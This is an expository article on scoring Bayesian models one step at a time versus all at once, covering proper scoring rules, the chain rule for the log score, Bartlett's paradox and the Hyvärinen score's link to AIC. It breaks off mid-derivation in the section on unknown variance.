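# Prequential and batch scoring of predictive models: when selecting the right model requires one-step-ahead forecasts

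## What does it mean to score a model one step at a time, or all at once?

Statisticians often have to choose among several probability models that could have produced a dataset. A common method is to penalise each model for predicting the data badly and keep the one with the smallest total penalty. In *prequential* scoring, the analyst uses the model to forecast each observation from the ones before it and adds up the penalties for these forecasts. In *batch* scoring, the analyst applies a single penalty to the joint density that the model gives to the whole dataset. The two totals are equal under the logarithmic score, the most familiar penalty. They differ under other penalties, and the difference can determine whether the analyst eventually selects the true model as the dataset grows.

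### Forecasts and penalties

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over possible outcomes. For whether it rains tomorrow, the forecast might be 70 per cent yes and 30 per cent no. For tomorrow's temperature, it is a density curve over the real line. A scoring rule S(x, Q) assigns a numerical penalty to the forecast Q when the outcome is x, so lower scores are better.

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, present scoring as a game against Nature. The player announces Q, Nature reveals x, and the player pays S(x, Q). If the player really believes the distribution P, the penalty to expect is

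S(P, Q) = the average of S(X, Q) when X has distribution P.

The rule is *proper* if the honest announcement Q = P always minimizes this average, and *strictly proper* if every other announcement makes it larger. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is one minus the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and announces q has an expected penalty of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating.

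The logarithmic score, S(x, Q) = −log q(x), avoids this. Here q(x) is the probability or density that the forecast gave to x. The same forecaster now expects a penalty of 0.61 for announcing 0.7, 0.76 for announcing 0.9, and infinity for announcing certainty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the general idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and to John McCarthy, who stated the condition in its present form in 1956.

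Every proper scoring rule comes with a *divergence*, the extra penalty to expect from forecasting Q when the truth is P:

D(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − S(P, P).

Under the logarithmic score, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p(x)/q(x) under P. It is 0.15 when the forecast probability is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.7, and it is (a − b)²/2 between two normal distributions with variance 1 and means a and b. Under any strictly proper rule, the divergence is zero only when the forecast is the truth, but the divergence of a wrong forecast depends on the rule. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, two rules can therefore rank two imperfect forecasters differently even on unlimited data.

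### From a model to a forecast

A statistical model is usually a whole family of distributions, one for each value of an unknown parameter θ. "Independent normal observations with variance 1 and some mean θ" yields no forecast until the analyst has dealt with θ. A Bayesian model does so by adding a prior distribution π(θ), which says how plausible each value is before the data come in, and averaging over it:

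p(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) π(θ) dθ.

This is the predictive density. Its value at the observed dataset is the model's *marginal likelihood*. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*, the number by which the data multiply the odds between them. After some observations, Bayes's rule turns the prior into a posterior distribution for θ. Averaging over the posterior instead of the prior gives the *one-step-ahead predictive distribution*, which is the model's distribution for the next observation given all the earlier ones.

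An analyst who knows little about θ often uses an *improper* prior, such as a constant density π(θ) = c over the whole real line. Its integral is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, and c is arbitrary. This causes few problems for forecasting, because c cancels from the posterior under Bayes's rule. But c remains in the marginal likelihood, so the Bayes factor between a model with a flat prior and one with no unknown parameter is proportional to c and can take any positive value, depending on the choice of c.

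A proper but very wide prior causes a milder form of the same problem. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, simulated 100 points from a straight-line relationship and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. When they gave the slope a prior variance of 1, the line correctly scored best, with a log marginal likelihood of −156.26 against −158.82 for the constant. When they raised the prior variance to 10,000 and kept the data the same, the line's score fell to −160.81 and the constant scored best.

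Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, proposed replacing the logarithmic score with a proper scoring rule that does not depend on the arbitrary constant c. Their main choice is the Hyvärinen score, which uses only the first and second derivatives of the log density, so multiplying the density by a constant does not change the score. Replacing the logarithmic score also makes it matter whether a model is scored one step at a time or all at once.

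### A zero mean or a free mean

Dawid and Musio show this by comparing two simple models. Under the *zero-mean model*, the observations x₁, x₂, … are independent draws from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the *free-mean model*, they are independent draws from N(θ, 1), where θ is unknown and has a flat prior.

The zero-mean model has nothing to learn, and its forecast is N(0, 1) every time. The free-mean forecast changes with the data. Write x̄ᵢ₋₁ for the mean of the first i − 1 observations. Given those observations, the posterior for θ is N(x̄ᵢ₋₁, 1/(i − 1)). The next observation is θ plus independent noise of variance 1, and the two variances add up to 1/(i − 1) + 1 = i/(i − 1). So the free-mean model's one-step-ahead predictive distribution for observation i is

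N(x̄ᵢ₋₁, i/(i − 1)), for i = 2, 3, 4, …

The variance of the Bayesian forecast is 2 for the second observation, 1.5 for the third and 1.01 for the hundred-and-first. A cruder forecaster could treat the running mean as the true θ and forecast N(x̄ᵢ₋₁, 1). The Bayesian forecast has a larger variance because it adds the posterior variance of θ.

There is no forecast for i = 1, because a flat prior spreads the first observation evenly over an infinite line. *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* (Shao, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) instead puts a wide but proper prior N(0, σ₀²) on θ in this same model. As σ₀ grows, the forecasts from the second observation onwards approach the formula above, while the logarithmic penalty on the first grows without limit, like log σ₀. This is an extreme case of the *start-up problem*, in which the first forecasts rest on little or no data and so are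 poor, undefined or dominated by the prior.

### Dawid's proposal and the two scores

Philip Dawid proposed the prequential approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). The word joins "predictive" and "sequential". The approach judges a statistical method by turning it into a forecasting system and looking at how well its one-step-ahead forecasts did. In the routine described in Dawid's slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, a forecaster who has seen the first i observations forecasts the next one, observes it, incurs a penalty, and then repeats the process with i increased by one. This makes sense even if the model isn't true.

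Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, attach a principle to this. An assessment should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed, and not on what the forecaster would have said had things gone otherwise. Someone checking a weather forecaster needs the list of announced probabilities and the record of rain, and nothing about the forecaster's methods. They also observe that a joint distribution for the whole sequence and a rule for forecasting after every possible history are two descriptions of the same thing, since each determines the other. A model therefore offers two objects to score. For n observations and a scoring rule S, they give

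prequential score = S(x₁, P₁) + S(x₂, P₂) + … + S(xₙ, Pₙ)

batch score = S((x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), P)

where Pᵢ is the model's one-step-ahead predictive distribution for observation i and P is its joint distribution for all n observations together. The rule S in the batch score has to accept a whole vector as a single outcome, which the logarithmic and Hyvärinen scores both do. Dawid and Musio call the batch score the multivariate score.

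A batch score can break the principle that Dawid and Vovk set out. The Hyvärinen score of the joint density depends on how steeply that density changes with x₁. This in turn depends on how the later forecasts would have changed if x₁ had been slightly different, so the score depends on forecasts that the model never issued.

Three made-up observations, 0.5, −0.3 and 1.0, show how prequential scoring works. The free-mean model has no forecast for the first, so scoring starts at the second for both models. Each forecast's penalty is its logarithmic score.

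| Observation | Zero-mean forecast | Penalty | Free-mean forecast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = −0.3 | N(0, 1) | 0.96 | N(0.5, 2) | 1.43 |
| x₃ = 1.0 | N(0, 1) | 1.42 | N(0.1, 1.5) | 1.39 |
| Total | | 2.38 | | 2.82 |

The zero-mean model is ahead by a little over 0.4. Its lead comes from x₂, which the free-mean model had to predict from a single observation; the free-mean model did slightly better on x₃. Scoring the pair (x₂, x₃) once, with its joint density given x₁, would give the same two totals, because the joint density is the product of the one-step-ahead densities and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

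People also use "batch" more loosely, for two procedures that never score a joint density for the whole dataset. In a fixed train/test split, the analyst fits the model once to a training portion and scores its forecasts for each remaining observation without updating the model. Cross-validation repeats such a split many times. In the leave-p-out version that Fong and Holmes write down, the analyst holds out p of the n observations, forecasts each of them from the other n − p, averages the penalties, and does this for every possible choice of the p. Both procedures score forecasts of single observations, as prequential scoring does. But in a fixed split the training data never grow, and in cross-validation the third observation may help forecast the eighth in one split while the eighth helps forecast the third in another. Dawid stresses that prequential scoring uses only earlier observations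 to forecast later ones.

### What counts as selecting the right model

A selection method is *consistent* if the probability that it picks the right model tends to one as the number of observations grows. *Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) takes the right model to be the candidate that predicts new data best. This is typically the true model, if the candidates include one and it is not too complicated.

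With *nested* models, where the smaller is a special case of the larger, more than one candidate can contain the true distribution. The zero-mean model is the free-mean model with θ = 0, so if the data come from N(0, 1), both models contain the true distribution. The usual convention, which *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) follows, is that the right answer is the smallest model that does. A consistent method must then settle on the zero-mean model when θ is 0 and on the free-mean model otherwise. The case θ = 0 is harder because the free-mean forecasts also approach N(0, 1), and in the long run the average penalty per observation is the same for both models.

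Models are *non-nested* when neither contains the other. Shao and colleagues compare a normal model with unknown mean and variance 1 against a normal model with mean 0 and unknown variance. Data from N(1, 1) fit only the first model, and data from N(0, 5) fit only the second. Both models contain N(0, 1), and because each has one parameter, neither is simpler when the data come from that distribution.

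Often none of the candidate models is true. A method can then at best select the candidate closest to the truth, and which one is closest depends on the divergence associated with the scoring rule. Shao and colleagues consider data from N(4, 3), which belongs to neither of their two models. The closest distribution to it is N(4, 1) in the unknown-mean model and N(0, 19) in the unknown-variance model. N(4, 1) is the closer of the two under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but N(0, 19) is closer under the divergence of the Hyvärinen score. Two analysts with unlimited data, one using the log score and the other the Hyvärinen score, would therefore choose different models without either making a mistake.

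The best model to select may change as the sample grows. Ding and colleagues simulated a moving-average process, in which each value combines the current random shock with the previous one, and fitted autoregressions, which predict each value from a number of past values. No autoregression with a finite number of past values is the true model for such data, and the number that predicted best kept increasing with the sample size. They argue that no method can select consistently in this situation.

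If the candidates include the true model, the probability that a consistent rule misses it approaches zero as the sample grows, but consistency doesn't determine how large the sample must be. A rule that always picked the smaller model up to a million observations, and only then used the data sensibly, could be consistent but useless to almost everyone. The true model also may not be the best choice at the available sample size. Ding and colleagues also generated data from an autoregression on ten past values and fitted models using up to fifteen. The ten-value model predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations but not with 100 or 500, because estimating so many coefficients from so few observations added more error than the extra terms removed.

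## Why do the two ways agree under the logarithmic score?

### The chain rule

By the definition of a conditional density, p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁). Repeating the step for n observations gives the chain rule:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

For a Bayesian model, the left side is the marginal likelihood. Each factor on the right is the density that a one-step-ahead predictive distribution gave to the observation that followed. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

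−log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The left side is now the batch score and the right side is the prequential score. They are equal even if the model is false or the observations are dependent. The derivation requires a logarithmic penalty because other penalties do not turn products of densities into sums.

The analyst can also take the observations in any order. To check this in the running example, we replace the flat prior on θ with the proper prior N(0, τ²), so that the free-mean model can forecast the first observation. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) derive the forecasts for this model in *The Bayesian Way*. With τ = 1, the forecast for observation i is N(s/i, 1 + 1/i), where s is the sum of the earlier observations. The table shows the scores for the values 0.5, −0.3 and 1.0, taken forwards and backwards.

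| Position | Forecast, order 0.5, −0.3, 1.0 | Penalty | Forecast, order 1.0, −0.3, 0.5 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N(0, 2) | 1.328 | N(0, 2) | 1.516 |
| Second | N(0.25, 1.5) | 1.223 | N(0.5, 1.5) | 1.335 |
| Third | N(0.07, 1.33) | 1.389 | N(0.23, 1.33) | 1.089 |
| Total | | 3.940 | | 3.940 |

Reordering the data changes every penalty but not the total, because the free-mean model is *exchangeable*, meaning that it gives a dataset the same joint density in any order. Exchangeable observations need not be independent. Before any data arrive, any two observations in this model have correlation τ²/(1 + τ²), or one half when τ = 1, because they share the unknown θ. A time-series model is not exchangeable, so shuffling its data changes the joint density, but the two scores still agree for any one ordering of the series.

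The zero-mean model's total on the same three values is 3.427, which is 0.513 lower. That difference is the log Bayes factor in favour of the zero-mean model, and it corresponds to odds of about 1.7 to 1. A Bayes factor therefore compares two models' forecasting records, and Dawid and Musio start from this reading when they consider replacing the logarithmic score. The reading also helps when neither model is true, because we can still compare their forecasts even though it is hard to say what the probability that a model is correct would mean.

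### Cross-validation over every split

Many datasets, such as measurements on 200 patients, have no natural order. Mattei (2019) remarks in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* that it would be odd to interpret the marginal likelihood through an ordering the data do not have. Fong and Holmes avoid choosing an ordering by averaging over all possible orderings.

Imagine a table with one row for each of the n! orderings of the data and one column for each position. Each cell holds the logarithmic penalty for the forecast made at that position in that ordering. Under an exchangeable model every row has the same total, the batch score, so the column averages also add up to the batch score. Column i averages over every way of choosing i − 1 observations to learn from and one of the others to forecast. This average is the leave-p-out cross-validation score with p = n − i + 1. Hence

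−log p(x₁, …, xₙ) = CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ,

where CVₚ is the leave-p-out score.

For the three values above, CV₃ is 1.377, CV₂ is 1.302 and CV₁ is 1.261, and they add up to 3.940 again. With n observations the sum covers 2ⁿ − 1 test sets, which for n = 100 is more than 10³⁰. That is too many to score separately, but the marginal likelihood gives the sum as a single integral.

The identity also shows how the marginal likelihood differs from the cross-validation people usually run. According to *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* (2026), leave-one-out cross-validation is the standard statistic for comparing models in Stan, a popular program for Bayesian inference. Leave-one-out uses only CV₁, where the model is trained on nearly all the data, while the marginal likelihood gives the same weight to CVₙ, where the forecast comes from the prior alone. Fong and Holmes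 point out that a tenth of the terms use, on average, less than 5 per cent of the data for training. Mattei also finds it a bit odd to allow a validation set as large as the whole dataset.

### Is it the only score that behaves this way?

Fong and Holmes also prove that, within a certain family of scores, the two ways agree only under the logarithmic score. In their set-up, a parameter value θ incurs a loss l(θ, x) on an observation x, and losses add up over observations. The analyst updates the prior by multiplying it by exp(−w × loss), where w is a positive constant, and rescaling. If the loss is minus the log density and w = 1, this is Bayes's rule.

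The penalty for a forecast of x is minus the logarithm of the posterior average of g(l(θ, x)), where g is some continuous decreasing function. (Fong and Holmes use the opposite sign, so that higher is better.) Fong and Holmes call g *coherent* if the one-step penalties add up to a single penalty computed in the same way from the prior and the total loss. This must hold for every prior, every set of parameter values and every number of observations. They prove that the only such function is g(l) = exp(−wl). Under Bayes's rule, g(l) is the density itself, so the total penalty is minus the log marginal likelihood.

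The core of the proof has two steps. If the prior puts all its weight on one value of θ, there is nothing to learn, and coherence requires g(a)g(b) = g(a + b) for any two losses a and b. A continuous decreasing function can satisfy this only if it has the form exp(−λl). If the prior is instead split between two values of θ, the algebra leaves two possibilities, λ = 0 and λ = w. The first gives every forecast the same score, so λ must equal w. The analyst must therefore score forecasts by the same criterion that the updating rule uses.

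When λ and w differ, the total loss can depend on the order of the data. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.9, and the two are equally likely at the start. The analyst learns by Bayes's rule but scores with the square root of the probability, so λ = ½ and w = 1. The total loss is then 0.975 for heads followed by tails and 0.961 for tails followed by heads. With λ = 1, it is −log 0.17 in either order.

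The theorem covers only scores whose penalties are the logarithm of a posterior average. The Hyvärinen score, which depends on derivatives of the predictive density, does not have that form. Neither does the score that Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026) use in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* to limit the influence of outliers. They consider data of which 80 per cent come from N(0, 1) and 20 per cent from N(0, 10²). One candidate is N(0, 1), which fits the bulk of the data, and the other is a heavy-tailed distribution wrongly centred at 3. Under the logarithmic score, an observation at 20 gives the first candidate a penalty of about 201 and the second only about 8.5, so a few such points can decide the comparison. Their alternative is a proper scoring rule whose penalty stays bounded as the forecast density at the observation goes to zero. They use the same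 rule for learning and scoring, as Fong and Holmes would also recommend, but they apply it in leave-one-out cross-validation and do not need sequential and batch totals to agree.

The theorem also assumes exchangeable data, and for a time series there is no reason to want a score that ignores order. Even with exchangeable data, order invariance alone does not single out the logarithmic score. The batch Hyvärinen score of an exchangeable model does not depend on the order either, but it does not equal the sum of the one-step-ahead scores. The theorem therefore gives an analyst who needs only one of the two totals no reason to keep the logarithmic score.

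### What happens as the data grow

The chain rule does not by itself make the Bayes factor select the right model. For that, the true model's lead must grow without limit. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution Q, and write K(M) for the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to any distribution in model M. K(M) is zero if the model contains the truth. Dawid and Musio give the large-sample behaviour in two cases. If K(M₂) is larger than K(M₁), then

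log Bayes factor for M₁ over M₂ ≈ n × (K(M₂) − K(M₁)),

with random fluctuations of order √n. If both models contain Q, and they have d₁ and d₂ parameters, then

log Bayes factor for M₁ over M₂ ≈ ½(d₂ − d₁) log n + a constant,

with fluctuations that stay bounded. The evidence against a false model thus grows in proportion to n, while the evidence against an unnecessarily large one grows only like log n. *Occam Factor for Gaussian Models With Unknown Variance Structure* (2021) reports the same two rates for nested exponential families, a broad class that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions.

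Chib and Kuffner (2016), in *Bayes Factor Consistency*, show where the log n comes from. Rearranging Bayes's rule gives, for any value of θ,

marginal likelihood = likelihood × prior density ÷ posterior density.

In the running example, take θ equal to the sample mean x̄. The free-mean model's likelihood there exceeds the zero-mean model's by a factor of exp(nx̄²/2). If the true mean is zero, nx̄² is the square of a standard normal variable, so this factor stays bounded in probability as n grows. The prior density at x̄ approaches π(0). But the posterior becomes narrower and taller, with variance close to 1/n and a height of about √(n/(2π)) at x̄. Dividing by that height lowers the free-mean model's log marginal likelihood by about ½ log n. In a larger model, each extra parameter lowers it by about the same amount.

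For the normal prior, Sosa and colleagues give the Bayes factor exactly. In logarithms, the version in favour of the free mean is

−½ log(1 + nτ²) + ½ nx̄² × nτ²/(1 + nτ²).

The first term is the penalty for the extra parameter, and the second is the reward for fitting the sample mean. If we average this expression over datasets with τ = 1, the two cases behave differently.

| Observations | Average log Bayes factor for the free mean, data from N(0, 1) | Same, data from N(0.3, 1) |
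|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | +2.6 |
| 10,000 | −4.1 | +446 |
| 1,000,000 | −6.4 | +44,994 |

When the true mean is zero, the Bayes factor wrongly favours the free-mean model in about 3 per cent of datasets of 100 observations, 0.24 per cent of datasets of 10,000 and 0.02 per cent of datasets of a million. The error rate goes to zero, as consistency requires, but slowly. In *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, Robert (2022) simulated this example with τ = 1, drawing 250 datasets under each model at three sample sizes. The Bayes factors for the two groups of datasets separated more clearly as n grew.

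Chib and Kuffner caution that these results are pointwise. For each fixed θ the Bayes factor eventually favours the right model, but no single sample size is enough for every θ. The average log Bayes factor favours the zero-mean model until about 530 observations if the true mean is 0.1, and until about 106,000 if it is 0.01.

### Why a wide prior rejects the larger model

Although the Bayes factor is consistent for any fixed τ, the choice of τ can change which model it favors at any given sample size. Suppose 100 observations have a sample mean of 0.3, which is three standard errors from zero. A conventional test would reject a zero mean with a p-value of 0.003. The table gives the comparison for four prior standard deviations.

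| τ | Log Bayes factor for the free mean | Odds | Posterior for θ: mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.1 | 8.6 to 1 for the free mean | 0.297, 0.0995 |
| 10 | −0.1 | 1.1 to 1 for the zero mean | 0.300, 0.100 |
| 100 | −2.4 | 11 to 1 for the zero mean | 0.300, 0.100 |
| 1,000 | −4.7 | 111 to 1 for the zero mean | 0.300, 0.100 |

The four priors lead to almost the same beliefs about θ and almost the same forecast for the next observation, but to different conclusions about which model is better. Beyond τ = 10, each tenfold widening of the prior lowers the free-mean model's log Bayes factor by another 2.3, the logarithm of 10. This decline has no limit, so a wide enough prior makes the zero-mean model win whatever the data. Statisticians call this *Bartlett's paradox*, after Bartlett's 1957 comment on a paper by Lindley (*Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference*,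 2025).

Before any data, the free-mean model forecasts N(0, 1 + τ²). If the first observation is 0.3, the model's penalty is 1.29 when τ = 1 and 5.52 when τ = 100. By the chain rule, this first forecast accounts for 4.24 of the 4.56 by which the two log Bayes factors differ. By the hundredth observation the two versions of the model give nearly identical forecasts, so Bartlett's paradox is a form of the start-up problem.

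The Bayes factor is not obviously at fault here. A model with τ = 100 gives θ less than a 1 per cent chance of lying between −1 and 1, and it forecast the data badly. The mistake may be using a wide prior to express ignorance, which *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* calls a common fallacy. On that view, the remedy is to think harder about the prior. But analysts often use wide priors by default, and these can reverse the choice of model while leaving conclusions about θ unchanged.

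This happens with real data too. Fong and Holmes used 332 records from a diabetes dataset to test whether a measure of family history improves predictions based on blood glucose and blood pressure. Under one default prior, the log marginal likelihood was −168.93 with the measure and −170.00 without it. When they multiplied the prior variance by ten, the figures became −173.10 and −173.05, so the evidence for the measure disappeared, although the posterior distribution of its coefficient had not visibly changed. Mattei shows a more extreme case with daily ozone levels in New York. Widening the prior on the regression coefficients lowers the posterior probabilities that wind speed, temperature and solar radiation matter, until the analysis excludes all three.

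Writers often confuse Bartlett's paradox with a related one. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) notes that some authors call Bartlett's paradox the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. As Robert describes it, Lindley's version keeps the prior fixed and lets n grow while the sample mean stays a fixed number of standard errors from zero. The p-value stays the same, but the Bayes factor increasingly favours the zero mean. The two paradoxes are similar because, with nx̄² held fixed, the Bayes factor in the formula above depends on n and τ only through the product nτ², so collecting more data has the same effect as widening the prior. At three standard errors and τ = 1, the Bayes factor starts to favour the zero mean at about 8,100 observations.

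### When the prior is improper

With a flat prior of density c, the Bayes factor for the free mean is

c × √(2π/n) × exp(nx̄²/2),

which comes to 22.6 × c for the 100 observations above. Setting c = 1 favours the free mean by almost 23 to 1, and setting c = 0.01 favours the zero mean by more than 4 to 1. Since c is arbitrary, the Bayes factor is undefined.

Robert attributes the difficulty to the need for a separate prior in each model, since improper priors cannot be rigorously normalised one model at a time. The constant cancels when both models share a parameter and its improper prior, such as the noise variance in two regressions, provided that the parameter means the same thing in both. In the running example only one model has a θ, so the constant does not cancel.

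One family of repairs uses some of the data to turn the improper prior into a proper posterior, then computes the Bayes factor on the rest. The intrinsic Bayes factor works this way, and Fong and Holmes arrive at a similar score by starting the scoring after a training phase. Robert objects that the answer depends on how one averages over the choice of training data. Dawid and Musio object that the repairs proposed so far often do not reproduce even the leading large-sample terms of an ordinary Bayes factor.

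Another approach keeps the Bayes factor and adjusts the prior odds between the models. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* describes Robert's 1993 proposal to shift these odds towards the larger model as its prior widens, so that the shift offsets the wider prior's effect on the Bayes factor.

Dawid and Musio instead replace the logarithmic score with the Hyvärinen score, which does not depend on c. But the Hyvärinen score does not obey the chain rule, so the analyst must choose between the sequential total and the batch total.

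## Why can scoring the whole dataset at once select the wrong model?

When one candidate model has an unnecessary parameter, scoring the whole dataset at once has a fixed chance of selecting that model, however much data the analyst collects. The advantages of batch scoring are that it takes one calculation instead of n, the order of the data doesn't matter if the model is exchangeable, and it works with improper priors under the Hyvärinen score.

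### The Hyvärinen score

For one observation x and a forecast with density q, the Hyvärinen score is

S(x, Q) = 2 × (log q)″(x) + [(log q)′(x)]²,

where (log q)′ is the slope of the log density and (log q)″ is its second derivative. For a vector of observations, the analyst differentiates with respect to each observation in turn and adds up the results. The second derivatives add up to the Laplacian of log q, and the squared slopes add up to the squared length of its gradient. The score is therefore twice the Laplacian plus the squared length of the gradient. Waghmare and Ziegel define it as half of this, which changes no comparison between models.

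A constant factor in q does not affect these derivatives, even if q has an infinite integral. The density only has to be finite at the observed data, and Dawid and Musio point out that this is the same as requiring a proper posterior.

To see why the score is proper, suppose that the true density is p. Integration by parts turns the average of 2(log q)″ into minus twice the average of (log q)′ × (log p)′. Completing the square then gives the expected score:

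S(P, Q) = average of [(log q)′ − (log p)′]² − average of [(log p)′]².

Only the first term, the divergence of the Hyvärinen score, depends on the forecast. It is zero when the two log densities have the same slope everywhere. The argument requires smooth densities and that p × (log q)′ vanish at the ends of the range. Some familiar distributions do not meet these conditions.

For a normal forecast N(μ, σ²), the slope of the log density at x is −(x − μ)/σ² and the second derivative is −1/σ². The score is therefore

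S(x, Q) = [(x − μ)² − 2σ²] / σ⁴.

The forecast N(0, 1) scores −2 if the outcome is 0, −1 if it is 1 and +2 if it is 2. If the truth is N(a, s²), the divergence of the forecast is

D(P, Q) = [(s² − σ²)²/s² + (a − μ)²] / σ⁴.

When both variances are 1, this is (a − μ)², exactly twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### From the batch score to AIC

Dawid and Musio work out the batch score for the normal linear model, which includes the running example. A vector y of n observations follows N(Xθ, σ²I), where X has a row for each observation and a column for each of p regressors, θ holds the p unknown coefficients, and the noise variance σ² is known. In the free-mean model, X is a single column of ones.

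They start with a proper prior, θ ~ N(m, V). The data then have a joint normal distribution with mean Xm and covariance matrix XVXᵀ + σ²I. Write μ for this mean and Φ for the inverse of the covariance matrix. The gradient of the log density is −Φ(y − μ), and the Laplacian is −tr Φ, where tr denotes the sum of the diagonal entries. Hence

batch score = ‖Φ(y − μ)‖² − 2 tr Φ.

As the prior becomes infinitely wide, Φ approaches Π/σ², where Π is the matrix that turns y into its least-squares residuals. This limit has determinant zero, so no proper normal distribution has this Φ. The logarithmic score becomes infinite because it uses the determinant, but the Hyvärinen score does not use it. The prior mean m also drops out, because Xm has no residuals.

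The squared length of the residual vector is the residual sum of squares, R, and the trace of Π is ν = n − p. Substituting these gives

batch score = (R − 2νσ²) / σ⁴.

Multiplying by σ² turns this into R/σ² + 2p − 2n. Since n is the same for every model, the batch score ranks models in the same order as R/σ² + 2p. For normal data with known variance, this is Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, which adds twice the number of parameters to minus twice the maximised log-likelihood. The equivalence holds only if all the models have the same σ².

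Every extra parameter thus costs 2, however many observations there are, whereas the Bayes factor's charge grows like log n.

### The running example

For the zero-mean and free-mean models with variance 1, the batch scores are

zero-mean: Σxᵢ² − 2n

free-mean: Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² − 2(n − 1).

The zero-mean model's score minus the free-mean model's score is nx̄² − 2. Lower scores are better, so the free-mean model is selected whenever nx̄² is greater than 2. For the three observations 0.5, −0.3 and 1.0, nx̄² is 0.48, so the zero-mean model is selected, with a score of −4.66 against −3.14 for the free-mean model.

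If the true mean is zero, √n × x̄ has a standard normal distribution at every sample size. The batch score selects the wrong model when this value is more than √2 from zero, which happens with probability 0.157. The table compares this with the Bayes factor for a prior standard deviation of τ = 1.

| Observations | Free mean wins the batch score if nx̄² exceeds | Chance of this error | Free mean wins the Bayes factor if nx̄² exceeds | Chance of this error |
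|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 15.7% | 4.7 | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 15.7% | 9.2 | 0.24% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 15.7% | 13.8 | 0.02% |

When the true mean differs from zero, the batch score selects the right model in large samples, because nx̄² grows in proportion to n and eventually passes any fixed threshold. Its low threshold also makes it more likely than the Bayes factor to select the right model in small samples. If the true mean is 0.3, the batch score selects the free-mean model in 94 per cent of datasets of 100 observations, compared with 80 per cent for the Bayes factor.

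The failure also occurs with a proper prior. If θ has the prior N(0, τ²), the free-mean model scores better in the batch comparison when nx̄² exceeds 2/(2 − s), where s = nτ²/(1 + nτ²). This threshold is always below the flat-prior value of 2 and approaches it as n grows, so the error is slightly more likely. With τ = 1 and 100 observations, the probability of error is just under 16 per cent.

The batch score does protect against wide priors. In the earlier example of 100 observations with a sample mean of 0.3, widening the prior reversed the Bayes factor. But the free-mean model's batch score is still lower than the zero-mean model's, by 7.02 when τ = 1 and by 7.00 when τ is 10, 100 or 1,000 or the prior is flat.

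Simulations of AIC in a more complicated setting show a similar error rate. *Quasi-Akaike information criterion of structural equation modeling with latent variables* (Kusano and Uchida, 2024) studies models of the relationships among hidden variables behind high-frequency data such as stock prices, using a version of AIC with an approximate likelihood. In 10,000 simulated datasets at each sample size, this criterion selected an over-fitted model 1,606 times with 100 observations, 1,583 times with 1,000, 1,539 times with 10,000 and 1,590 times with 100,000. The paper also proves that the probability of choosing a misspecified model goes to zero as the sample grows, so here too the lasting error is choosing too many parameters.

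The problem grows with the number of unnecessary parameters to choose from. Gerardos (2025), in *Model selection for stochastic dynamics*, lists this inconsistency as a limitation of AIC when searching large libraries of candidate terms in equations for randomly changing quantities. Suppose a regression has ten unnecessary, uncorrelated regressors and the analyst may include any subset of them. AIC leaves out each one with probability 0.843, so it includes at least one with probability 1 − 0.843¹⁰, or 82 per cent.

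### Why more data do not help

The batch Hyvärinen score is a leave-one-out score. It is the sum, over all i, of the one-dimensional Hyvärinen scores for forecasting xᵢ from all the other observations, including later ones. This holds because the joint density of the data equals the density of xᵢ given the other observations, times a factor that does not involve xᵢ. Differentiating the log of the joint density with respect to xᵢ removes that factor.

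In the free-mean model, the forecast of xᵢ from the others is normal with variance n/(n − 1), centred on their mean. If the true mean is zero, the expected penalty for this forecast is exactly 1/n higher than for N(0, 1). Over all n forecasts, the zero-mean model therefore leads by 1 on average. This average lead does not grow with the sample size, because extra data add forecasts but reduce the extra penalty on each one in proportion. The standard deviation of the lead across datasets is √2, which does not depend on n either.

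The logarithmic batch score avoids this problem because, by the chain rule, it includes the model's forecasts from few observations, which an unnecessary parameter worsens most. The Hyvärinen score includes these forecasts only if the analyst adds up the one-step-ahead scores.

### When the variance is unknown

The batch score fails in the same way when σ² is unknown. Dawid and Musio use the standard improper prior for this case, which is flat in the coefficients and proportional to 1/φ in the precision φ = 1/σ². Integrating out both gives a joint density proportional to R^(−ν/2). Differentiating its logarithm gives

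batch score = −(ν − 4) / σ̂²,

where σ̂² = R/ν is the usual estimate of the variance. A model with a smaller estimated variance scores better, and so does a model with more degrees of freedom, which is how the score charges for parameters.

In the running example, the free-mean model now wins when

nx̄² / S² > (2n − 5) / (n − 5),

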